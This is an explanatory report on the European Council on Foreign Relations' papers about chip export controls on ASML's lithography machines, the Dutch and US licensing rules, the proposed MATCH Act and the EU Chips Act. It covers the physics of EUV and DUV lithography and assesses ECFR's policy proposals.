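# The European Council on Foreign Relations on chip export controls, ASML and the EU Chips Act

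## ECFR, its authors and the chip supply chain

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is a think-tank that studies European foreign and security policy and tries to influence it. Several of its writers work on geoeconomics, the use of trade, technology and finance for political ends, and since the early 2020s they have argued about how Europe should use its position in the computer chip supply chain. Europe makes few of the most advanced chips, but a Dutch company, ASML, builds machines that every maker of such chips needs. This position gives rise to three policy disputes: which machines ASML may sell to China, how the EU should support its chip industry under the Chips Act of 2023, and whether Europe should threaten to withhold chip tools when the United States or China puts pressure on it.

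### The organisation and its funding

ECFR began work in October 2007. According to the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis's website, fifty founding members created it under the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, the former German foreign minister Joschka Fischer and Mabel van Oranje. The first money came from George Soros's Open Society Foundations and a handful of other donors. Despite its name, ECFR is unconnected to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. According to its entry in the Charity Commission's public register for England and Wales, it has no connection to the EU's institutions.

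ECFR has offices in Berlin, London, Madrid, Paris, Rome, Sofia and Warsaw, an outpost in Washington and a presence in Brussels, with more than 90 staff. The "Council" in its name is a body of over two hundred politicians, officials, business leaders and thinkers, which meets in full once a year. Its members include serving foreign ministers and former prime ministers, so a proposal in an ECFR paper can fairly directly reach people who could act on it.

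ECFR lists governments, foundations and companies on its donor page, *Our funding*, but gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell how much any one donor matters. The list includes the foreign and defence ministries of the Netherlands, whose government decides on ASML's exports, as well as the European Commission and ministries in France, Germany and Japan. It includes no chipmaker or maker of chip tools, though it does include Mercedes-Benz and Nokia, which depend on chips for their products. ECFR's British charity took in £6.6m in 2023, including a single government grant of £6,940, but it had just 17 employees, so its accounts probably leave out much of the wider network. ECFR still names the Open Society Foundations first among its funders in the notes to *Brussels hold'em*, a 2025 policy brief by Tobias Gehrke.

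ECFR takes no collective positions, so it has no policy on ASML or the Chips Act. Each publication represents only its authors' views at the time of writing.

### The authors

Gehrke is the central figure, having written or co-written three of the five papers listed at the end of this section. He is a senior policy fellow who covers economic security, European economic strategy and competition between the great powers. In 2023 he worked from the Berlin office and led ECFR's Geoeconomics Initiative. He was a research fellow at the Egmont Institute, a foreign-policy institute in Brussels, from 2017 to 2022 and remains an associate there, according to the institute's *Tobias Gehrke* page. He holds a doctorate from Ghent University and earlier worked in the European Commission's trade department, according to Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch foreign-affairs magazine. His background is in trade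 policy, and his papers deal far more with legal powers and bargaining than with chipmaking machines.

Julian Ringhof, his co-author in 2023, had more technical training, with a first degree in mechanical engineering from the University of San Diego and a master's in technology policy from Cambridge. He had also been a visiting expert in the Commission department that handles digital policy. He has since left ECFR. Chiara Malaponti coordinates ECFR's Geoeconomics and Tech programme and studied international relations and economics in Milan and Halle. Nina Schmelzer, who wrote with Gehrke in 2026, is a research assistant in Berlin on DARE*, an ECFR initiative. She studied international affairs at the Hertie School, also in Berlin, and previously worked on climate and security at the consultancy adelphi.

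ECFR's biographies of the four mention no job in the chip industry. That is normal for a foreign-policy institute, but their technical claims are best read alongside what engineers and manufacturers publish.

### One AI chip, from design to wafer

Nvidia, an American company, designs processors that train and run large AI models. The industry calls the processing power they supply "compute". Nvidia owns no factory that could make these processors, so it relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs.

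TSMC starts with a blank silicon disc, called a wafer, and builds the chip up in layers. For each layer, it deposits a film of material and covers it with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. In the next step, lithography, a machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the blueprint for that layer, and shrinks the image onto the wafer. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and gases etch away unneeded material. TSMC may also bombard what is left with ions to adjust its electrical properties. It then strips off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025.

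TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the most intricate layers of its chips, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, identifies TSMC and ASML as the chip industry's two chokepoints and stresses how closely they are connected. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can stop every step after it.

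ASML has chokepoints of its own. It buys from about 5,100 suppliers, and a few of them have no obvious replacement. Zeiss, a German optics company, has supplied the optics for every ASML lithography system since the late 1980s. Malaponti writes in ECFR's *Chips on the menu* (2025) that ASML could not produce its machines without these optics. The mirrors in an EUV machine are hard to make. They carry more than 100 thin layers of material, and Zeiss has to polish them extremely flat. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, if one were the size of Germany, its highest hill would be a millimetre tall.

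The EUV light is just as hard to produce. Inside the source, a generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, this happens 50,000 times a second. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the source in the United States, and the German firm Trumpf supplies the laser that drives it. The American-developed technology in the machine is one reason Washington can claim a say over equipment that ASML assembles in the Netherlands.

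Chip-producing regions therefore depend on one another. The European technology policy think-tank interface notes that Asian chip factories rely on European equipment and chemicals, while Europe relies on Asian factories. Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, describes a similar mutual dependence for advanced AI chips that also includes the United States. A government that cut off one of these supplies would usually hurt some of its own companies too.

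### EUV, DUV and repeated patterning

The older and more widely used technology is deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. How fine a pattern either kind of machine can print depends on a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Engineers can make smaller features by shortening the wavelength, increasing NA or reducing k₁.

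DUV machines for the finer layers use light of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which improves these machines without changing the light by putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. This raised the numerical aperture from below 1 to as much as 1.35. 193 nanometres divided by 1.35 is about 143 nanometres. The smallest features that ASML quotes for this light, 38 nanometres, therefore correspond to a k₁ of roughly 0.27, so immersion DUV is already close to the physical limit for a single exposure.

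EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs it, including glass, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Their numerical apertures are smaller, at 0.33 in the standard machines and 0.55 in the newest, but the much shorter wavelength more than compensates. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives about 41 and 25 nanometres. For an equal k₁, EUV therefore prints features 3.5 to 6 times finer than immersion DUV.

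A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by printing one layer in several passes. It splits a dense pattern across two or more masks, prints every second line, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Three ASML engineers, Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, describe this in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* as the standard way to print finer patterns with 193-nanometre light before EUV arrived. Every extra pass adds a mask and more process steps, and it has to line up with the previous pass to within nanometres, because a misplaced line can ruin the chip. EUV usually prints the same layer in one exposure, with fewer steps and a higher share of working chips.

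So immersion DUV can make fairly advanced chips, but more slowly and at greater expense. China's experience fits this. ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* (2025) reports that Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC struggled to raise output of chips at seven nanometres and below because they lacked better lithography machines. ("Seven nanometres" is the name of a generation of chips and no longer the size of any one part.) The article does not show that SMIC was unable to make such chips at all.

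EUV has not made DUV obsolete, even for the most advanced chips. DUV machines still print most of the layers in the world's chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC use both kinds of machine on the same wafer. Unlike in EUV, ASML has competition in DUV, since Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines. ECFR's *The power of control*, which Gehrke and Ringhof published in 2023, therefore overstates ASML's position when it counts DUV among the equipment that only the Netherlands supplies. The AI foreign policy article puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at 79%, which is dominant but not a monopoly.

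### Why the machines need their maker

Buying a lithography machine also starts a long-term relationship with its supplier. About 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, some with second or third owners after refurbishment. They need constant adjustment because the light pulses warm the optics, and shifts of a few thousandths of a degree or a few nanometres are enough to produce defective chips. Thousands of small actuators keep correcting the position of the lenses or mirrors, and software adjusts the exposures using measurements from the wafers. All of this has to be kept calibrated, and worn parts have to be replaced.

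Older machines have different problems. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those machines are still running, mostly making simpler chips. To keep them going until at least 2035, the company has had to redesign obsolete electronic components and recover documentation as the engineers who knew the machines retire. A customer could do some of this alone, but without ASML's designs and supplier contacts.

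Servicing can also make an installed machine better. In 2025 ASML upgraded its latest standard EUV machines in customers' factories to their full specification of 220 wafers an hour. ASML reported in its annual results that service and upgrades together brought in about a quarter of its sales that year. A government that wants to limit what a foreign factory can produce can therefore restrict spare parts, software and engineers' visits, as well as the sale of machines. Those servicing restrictions also affect machines exported years ago. How quickly output would fall depends on the customer's stock of parts and the skill of its own technicians.

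### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good or technology to a buyer abroad. The exporter applies, and officials consider the item, the buyer and the likely use before deciding. The EU has common rules and a common list for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, but member states grant the licences and can control further items for public security reasons. ASML therefore applies to the Dutch government, while the German government would decide on any Zeiss optics exported from Germany on their own.

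### The ECFR papers

- May 2023: Gehrke and Ringhof, *The Power of Control*
- March 2025: Gehrke, *Brussels Hold'em*
- Spring 2025, with a correction on 19 June: Malaponti, *Chips on the menu*
- Summer 2025: *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*
- 2026: Gehrke and Schmelzer, *Beijing hold'em*

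## The restrictions on ASML's exports and ECFR's case for a European export control policy

The first restriction on ASML's sales to China covered EUV machines. It needed no new law because the machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 42 states agree which dual-use goods to control. Each state makes its own licensing decisions, so the Dutch government only had to refuse a licence. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early-2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the restriction to 2019, while Gehrke and Ringhof give 2018. The difference matters little because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, according to *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report reposted by XM.

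On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted a much wider range of technology. It set thresholds for three kinds of chip: processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. Eleven types of American equipment are used only to make chips this advanced. Selling them to any factory in China now required a licence, which officials would normally refuse if the owner was Chinese. Whether a factory could buy general-purpose equipment depended on what it made. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could still buy it for plants making 28-nanometre chips, but not for those making 14-nanometre ones.

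The American export controls could not work for long without Dutch and Japanese support, because companies in those countries dominated lithography and might also have developed replacements for the American tools. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In late January 2023 the three governments agreed to act together. They published no text, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, and some officials would only call the agreement an "understanding". CSIS inferred from the American rules and Dutch law that it covered immersion DUV machines. The Dutch government confirmed this in March, when it announced controls on them.

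### The Dutch licensing rules

The government published the details in June in its official gazette, the Staatscourant. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence but does not ban sales. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. The minister can attach conditions to a licence or later withdraw it on foreign-policy or security grounds. The government soon used this power. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked a licence for two advanced models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a few customers in China.

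The rule identifies machines by two measurements. One is the smallest feature they can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less. Officials calculate this with the Rayleigh formula. The Wassenaar list used a k₁ of 0.35 in the formula, which gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, for an immersion machine, so the machine was not controlled. The Dutch rule uses 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres, so the same machine is controlled. Older "dry" machines, which have no water under the lens, are still not controlled, because their numerical aperture (the divisor in the formula) is below 1 and the result is therefore always above 48 nanometres.

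The other measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Repeated patterning depends on overlay, so it is a reasonable guide to whether a DUV machine can help make advanced chips. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In ASML's range, these are the NXT:2000i and later immersion models, as the company explained in Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*.

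The government has since extended the controls twice. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024) added machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025) added inspection and deposition tools and software for optimising DUV masks. The 2025 regulation also covers equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled lithography machine by as little as 1%, so a Chinese factory cannot freely buy upgrades for machines it already owns.

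In the latest change, the European Commission added many of the Dutch items to the EU's common control list in September 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) then removed them from the national list, effective 15 November. The Dutch government still decides on ASML's applications under both lists.

| Machines | Licence required since | List since November 2025 |
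|---|---|---|
| EUV | Before the 2023 rule | EU |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV | 1 September 2023 | EU |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion DUV | 7 September 2024 (US licence for some factories from late 2023) | Dutch |
| Dry DUV | Outside these lithography controls | None |

### How American parts brought older machines under US law

The United States brought the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i under its export controls almost a year before the Dutch government acted. US export law can apply to a foreign product that contains American parts or technology. For goods going to China, the controlled American content normally has to exceed 25% of the product's value. In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut that threshold to zero for immersion machines in the 1.50 to 2.40 nanometre band if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips, so a single controlled American part was enough for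 US law to apply. A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers some goods made abroad with American technology even if they contain no American parts.

Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had to work with two licensing systems. The zero threshold did not apply, however, to machines from a country that controlled them itself. When the Dutch government adopted the same overlay band in September 2024, ASML could apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company welcomed the change as a way to harmonise licensing. China's Commerce Ministry saw it as a result of American coercion, according to Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*.

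The Netherlands had regained the right to decide on individual sales only by adopting an American technical threshold. If it dropped that threshold, the exception would lapse and ASML would again need permission from Washington.

### Gehrke and Ringhof's argument

*The power of control* appeared in May 2023, after the Dutch government had announced its DUV controls but before it published them. Gehrke and Ringhof first describe how the purpose of export controls has changed. After the cold war, governments mostly used them to keep weapons and dual-use goods from dangerous buyers. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 added broader aims, including a strong industrial base and technological leadership. The first Trump administration then targeted individual Chinese companies, and the Biden administration set out to keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies.

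The authors accept that the security concern is real. Advanced chips go into weapons as well as commercial products, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it hard to separate the two. But they also see a commercial motive in the American rules. The October 2022 package covered memory chips, which they describe as largely commodity products with no clear link to AI or modern weapons, in a market where China was gaining share. This is their weakest evidence, because Nvidia's AI processors already used high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM, and Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The argument is more convincing for flash storage.

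EU law gives Europe much less scope to respond with similar controls. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 mostly follows the lists agreed in Wassenaar and similar forums, and it does not single out countries. It covers only items with a possible military use, so the EU cannot use it to restrict exports of a purely commercial technology, even if Europe fears becoming dependent on another country for that technology. The Wassenaar list changes slowly. Officials told ECFR that adding a technology can take around three years, and Russia, as a member, can block any addition.

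For DUV machines, the Dutch government relied on Article 9 of the regulation, which allows national controls for reasons of "public security". According to Gehrke and Ringhof, no member state had used it this way before. They identify three Dutch aims: keeping the machines out of undesirable military use, preventing long-term strategic dependencies and maintaining Dutch technological leadership. The explanatory note to the rule that followed in June is more guarded. It discusses weapons at length and then mentions only "other, significant" long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

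ECFR sees several dangers when one country controls exports alone. ASML needs no export licence to sell a machine to a buyer elsewhere in the EU, and that buyer's government might then allow its export to China. German law would not automatically stop Zeiss or Trumpf from selling China the optics and lasers that ASML depends on. China could also punish a single member state, as it did when it cut off trade with Lithuania in 2021, and the damage could spread through the single market. If China challenged the Dutch controls at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend a decision it had not made.

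Their main argument was that the Netherlands had negotiated with Washington largely on American terms because the EU had no agreed position on which technology sales to China threatened its security. They warned that the US would keep setting the terms in bilateral deals unless Europeans defined their own security interests. But they saw some room for influence, because Washington knew that its controls would fail without allies.

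### What they proposed

Gehrke and Ringhof wanted the EU to start with a "strategic technology doctrine". Governments would identify the technologies that matter to European security, compare Europe's strengths with China's, and agree when restrictions are justified. They argued that the aim should not be to hold back another country's technological progress. Yet they also wanted to control exports of lithography optics and lasers to protect Europe's lead, and it is hard to see how Europe could do that without slowing the country trying to catch up.

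ECFR compared three options for export controls. Leaving the 2021 regulation unchanged would preserve national flexibility, but member states would still face the dangers of acting alone. Replacing it could create a broader EU list and clearer aims, but the last revision had taken nearly five years and governments were unlikely to give up more power soon. ECFR preferred the third option, which was to keep the regulation and add a joint risk framework modelled on the EU's guidelines for 5G network security. Member states would agree what "public security" covers and share an analysis of the likely effects before restricting a product. The framework would not be binding, and national governments would still issue the licences.

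They also proposed a new legal instrument for strategic goods with no military use, such as clean-energy technology. A member state or the Commission could suggest restricting exports of a particular product to a particular country. The Commission would lead a joint analysis, and ministers would then decide by qualified majority, so no single government could block the measure. They also proposed an interim arrangement outside the EU, in which willing Wassenaar members would add new technologies to a supplementary list without Russia's consent.

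The joint framework was the more realistic of these ideas because it left the final decision with national governments. Export controls touch on national security, and governments guard that power closely. The paper raises this as an obstacle to replacing the regulation, but it also applies to the new instrument. Majority voting makes the obstacle worse because a country could be outvoted on its own company's exports and then bear most of the lost sales and any retaliation. The paper does not explain why governments that would refuse a new regulation would accept this instrument.

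In its 2025 update, the Commission used its existing power to amend the EU list, without new legislation. Every member state must now require a licence to export newer DUV models, such as the NXT:2000i, to China, which closes the gap for those models. The gap remains for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which only the Dutch list covers, although Article 10 of the regulation allows other countries to apply Dutch controls.

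### Whether controls slow China

A common objection to broad controls is that they lose force over time and encourage China to build its own substitutes. Gehrke and Ringhof accept in part, agreeing that when American firms leave the Chinese market, other countries' firms fill the gap. Coordination among allies can prevent that, but a Chinese chipmaker that has lost access to ASML still has an incentive to support a Chinese supplier instead.

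There is some evidence of this effect. Xi Jinping pushed harder for technological self-reliance after Washington targeted Huawei and ZTE in 2018, and after October 2022 Beijing pressed Chinese companies to drop foreign suppliers. But Chinese leaders have wanted self-reliance since Mao, so the controls are not the only cause.

The technical evidence suggests that the controls delayed China's progress in chipmaking, at least in the early years. In 2023 the most advanced machines from SMEE, China's leading lithography company, were dry DUV prototypes. CSIS judged SMEE's DUV technology to be more than 15 years behind that of its Dutch and Japanese rivals. Huawei and SMIC also had trouble raising output of advanced chips, which is consistent with a delay. Chinese companies had rushed to buy foreign equipment before the controls began, which probably softened the initial effect. That equipment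 could remain useful for a long time if the companies can maintain it.

*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), a more recent paper from the same think-tank, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. For Europe, a few years' delay may be worth having if the aim is to limit China's military capabilities. But if the aim is to preserve Europe's lead in lithography, controls that help a Chinese rival find customers could eventually erode that lead.

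ASML has not yet suffered an obvious overall loss from the export controls. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the company had record sales of €11.7bn in the third quarter of 2026 and expected China to provide about 20% of its sales that year. But demand from the AI boom drove the record, so the figures do not show what ASML would have earned without the controls.

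### The MATCH Act and renewed pressure in 2026

American policy has become less consistent since 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to comply with earlier US limits, but it reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The administration still considers H200 sales case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

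Members of Congress, by contrast, moved in July 2026 to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, targets chipmaking equipment.

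The MATCH Act would cover immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules or face American restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The ban on servicing could matter most because the machines depend heavily on their maker. JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

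The Dutch government has tried to stay close to Washington while opposing the bill. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, and lobbied against the bill on the same visit (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By November the government's tone was sharper, and it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

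He was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). 葉 reports that the White House told the EU the initiative came from Congress alone. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says his was the last approval that congressional leaders needed. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December.

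### Which of the 2023 predictions held

Gehrke and Ringhof were right that American pressure would continue and that Europe would face more controls on more technologies. The zero-content rule came five months after their paper, and the Dutch government then adopted the American threshold, much as they had feared. They also expected China to develop its own export controls as leverage, which it did, most visibly with rare earths in 2025.

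Their forecast about American politics was only partly right. They thought a Republican White House might be more willing to force Europe to comply, but a Democratic administration imposed the zero-content rule, and under Trump the strongest pressure on ASML has come from Congress. They also said the 2018 law came from a firm bipartisan consensus. That consensus still has support in Congress, but the Trump administration's decisions on Nvidia show that a president can put sales ahead of minimizing China's access to compute.

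ECFR's warning that a country acting alone would be exposed looks sound, but events have not shown that a common European policy would have protected ASML. The EU added the newer DUV machines to its export control list in 2025, and American lawmakers still sought wider restrictions a year later. A common policy might give the Netherlands more support in negotiations, but ASML's machines would still contain the American parts that gave Washington legal authority over the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

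## The EU Chips Act and ECFR's case for building on European strengths

Export controls govern who may buy Europe's chip technology, while the EU Chips Act (Regulation 2023/1781) is meant to give Europe more of it. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in her 2021 State of the Union address, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Pandemic chip shortages, which hit carmakers especially hard, made it more urgent. The Act took effect on 21 September 2023.

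### The three pillars

Pillar I pays for research and for moving its results from the laboratory to the factory. It has set up five pilot lines, where companies can test new processes before mass production, along with a shared design platform and a network of advice centres. It also supports quantum chips and a fund for young companies.

Under Pillar II, national governments, not the EU budget, subsidise factories, and the Commission approves the subsidies case by case under its state aid rules. A plant has to be "first of a kind", meaning it brings a product or process that Europe does not yet have. Recognised plants get faster permits and in return must prioritise certain orders in a crisis.

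Pillar III covers monitoring and crisis powers. A European Semiconductor Board of national officials, chaired by the Commission, watches for disruptions. If a severe shortage threatens critical sectors such as healthcare or defence, EU ministers can declare a crisis for up to 12 months. The Commission can then demand information from companies, buy chips on behalf of several governments, and order recognised factories to supply critical sectors first, though the usefulness of such orders depends on the factories Europe has.

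### The 20% target

The Act's main target is to raise Europe's share of world chip production from 10% in 2020 to 20% in 2030. The growth this requires depends on the whole market:

growth in European output = (target share / starting share) × growth in the world market

If the market doubles, Europe has to produce four times as much to raise its share from 10% to 20%. A 2024 report on the EU's digital targets forecast a share of only 11.7% by 2030, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*. Even that share would require Europe to produce 2.3 times as much if the market doubled.

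The market is now growing much faster. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) gives worldwide sales of $796bn in 2025 and a forecast of $1.91tn for 2027. Europe's current share is below 10%, so it would need almost five times its 2025 sales to reach 20% of the 2027 market. Some of that increase could come from higher prices rather than more chips.

AI makes the target even harder to reach. The same briefing forecasts that AI-related chips will account for more than 70% of the market by 2030. If Europe sold none of them, it would need two-thirds of the rest of the market to reach 20% overall. Pursuing the target therefore pushes Europe towards AI chips, where it is weakest.

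The European Commission's current figure for Europe's share counts only the revenues of companies headquartered in the EU, including equipment makers, according to a footnote in its plan for a second Chips Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). ASML's sales therefore raise Europe's share. The flagship project under Pillar II, however, was an Intel plant in Magdeburg, Germany, which would not count because Intel is an American company.

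### The money and the results so far

Most of the money for European chips is outside the Commission's control. Public and private investors have announced around €100bn since the Commission proposed the Act, Malaponti wrote for ECFR in *Chips on the menu* (2025), and the EU budget was to cover €3.3bn of it, or about 3%. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels economics think-tank Bruegel, puts the Commission's part higher, at €4.5bn of the €43bn in public investment that the Act was meant to stimulate.

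Actual subsidies have been slower to arrive. Bruegel calculates that the Commission had approved €13.75bn in state aid by December 2025. The US Commerce Department had already awarded $33.7bn in grants and $5.5bn in loans by January 2025.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, called the 20% target "essentially aspirational" in 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund, the auditors also found the Act's targets, monitoring and timelines unclear and asked for an "urgent reality check". Bruegel, drawing on their report, sees another problem in European demand, most of which comes from carmakers and industrial firms that do not rely on the most advanced chips. Intel's experience supports this. In July 2025 it cancelled its planned €30bn plant in Magdeburg, and its chief executive cited a lack of customer commitments.

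The Commission's own evaluation is more positive but agrees on the main point. It says the Act has created new research facilities and a new system of coordination. It also says that European sovereignty "has not yet materially improved", that private investors provide too little money for growing companies, and that part of the fund for start-ups ran out within two years. The evaluation covers the period up to November 2025, barely two years after the Act took effect. Factories take longer than that to build, so it is too early to judge Pillar II by its output.

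Estimates of the investment under Pillar II also vary. The Commission's proposal puts it at more than €52bn, while its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* (November 2026) gives just over €33bn. The lower figure covers only projects with approved state aid, which may explain the gap. Neither figure shows how much the companies would have invested without subsidies.

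### Finding narrow positions

Gehrke and Ringhof set out a different approach to technology policy in ECFR's *Indispensable leverage*, which they wrote around the time the Act took effect. They accept the need for de-risking, which means reducing dependence on foreign suppliers without ending trade, but argue that Europe should also keep other countries dependent on it for certain technologies.

ECFR thinks the EU should look for narrow products that an entire industry needs, which often come from specialised suppliers at the industry's edges. In quantum technology, these could be lenses, lasers, cooling systems or single-photon detectors. In mining, where Europe extracts little, it could be the machinery. ECFR considers it neither realistic nor desirable for the EU to lead whole sectors, because it lacks the resources and trying would draw it into a subsidy race while it also has to pay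 for climate policy and rebuilding Ukraine.

The article's main test of such a position is how quickly others could replace the product or invent a way around it. ASML's EUV machines, which took decades to develop, do very well on this test. Nokia and Ericsson, which lead in 5G equipment alongside China's Huawei, do less well because a more open network design called Open RAN could let new competitors in.

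Gehrke and Ringhof also consider where a product's own inputs come from. Europe's position in wind turbines is weaker because China controls many of the raw materials. Supplying materials and chemicals can also be a source of power, since many industries depend on them. They want the EU to map what China still needs from abroad and how Beijing is trying to end that dependence. The Netherlands and Germany had begun to study their own industries in this way, but national studies cannot show how companies depend on one another across the single market.

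They expect the leverage from indispensable products to discourage economic pressure but do not claim that it prevents wars, since Russia invaded Ukraine despite its dependence on Western technology.

### Malaponti's plan for chips

*Chips on the menu* applies this thinking to the Chips Act. Malaponti argues that the pandemic had made the Act too defensive. It focused on Europe's weaknesses and did not set out where Europe was ahead, how to protect that lead or where to look for new strengths. Because member states provided most of the public money, the Act also set them against one another in a subsidy race.

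Her model is Japan, whose economic security strategy aims at "maintaining, boosting and obtaining strategic indispensability". In 2024 the Japan Investment Corporation, which the trade ministry oversees, bought JSR, the world's largest maker of photoresist, and took it off the stock market to keep it in Japanese hands. The purchase shows how far Japan is willing to go for this strategy, but Malaponti gives no example of JSR's position protecting the country from pressure. State ownership also cannot stop a foreign competitor from developing a better photoresist.

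For Europe, she put her hopes in the Semiconductor Coalition, which Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain launched in March 2025. These governments could use their contacts with companies to give the Commission the industrial detail it lacked. They also had the political influence to win a dedicated chip budget in the EU's next seven-year spending plan, an idea she took from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. She suggested stressing the importance of chips for defence, since governments were already raising their military budgets.

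By September 2025, all 27 member states had signed the coalition's declaration. That gave it more authority, but probably made it harder to concentrate money on a few strong companies, because every government could now ask what its own industry would get.

### How Chips Act 2.0 compares

The Commission published its proposal on 3 June 2026. It would replace the 2023 Act but keep the three pillars.

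The proposal makes "indispensability" part of a general objective and a criterion for "strategic projects", a new category of large cross-border investments. This is close to ECFR's language, but there is no evidence that ECFR influenced it. Japan was using the term before either ECFR article, and the Commission cites Draghi and the coalition's declaration as background. The term appears beside resilience and prosperity but is not among the 37 legal definitions, so it gives officials no way to choose between an equipment maker and a chip factory. In January the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the analysis behind draft laws, rejected the first impact assessment, partly for the related reason that the Commission had not made clear how much sovereignty it wanted for different types of chip. The board accepted a revised version in March, with reservations.

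The proposal departs furthest from ECFR's advice in its priorities. Its highest priority is a leading-edge open foundry, a factory that makes advanced chips for outside customers. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. The foundry would put money where Europe has few existing strengths, although a single foundry is not an attempt to lead a whole sector. Other changes fit ECFR's advice better. The first-of-a-kind rules would explicitly cover chip equipment, its key components and specialty materials, so a supplier like Zeiss could qualify for support.

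The Commission would study the supply chain in more depth and spend about €70m on a platform where companies share information. According to its summary, the purpose is to find vulnerabilities, dependencies and future needs. ECFR also wanted a map of what others need from Europe, but the summary does not mention one.

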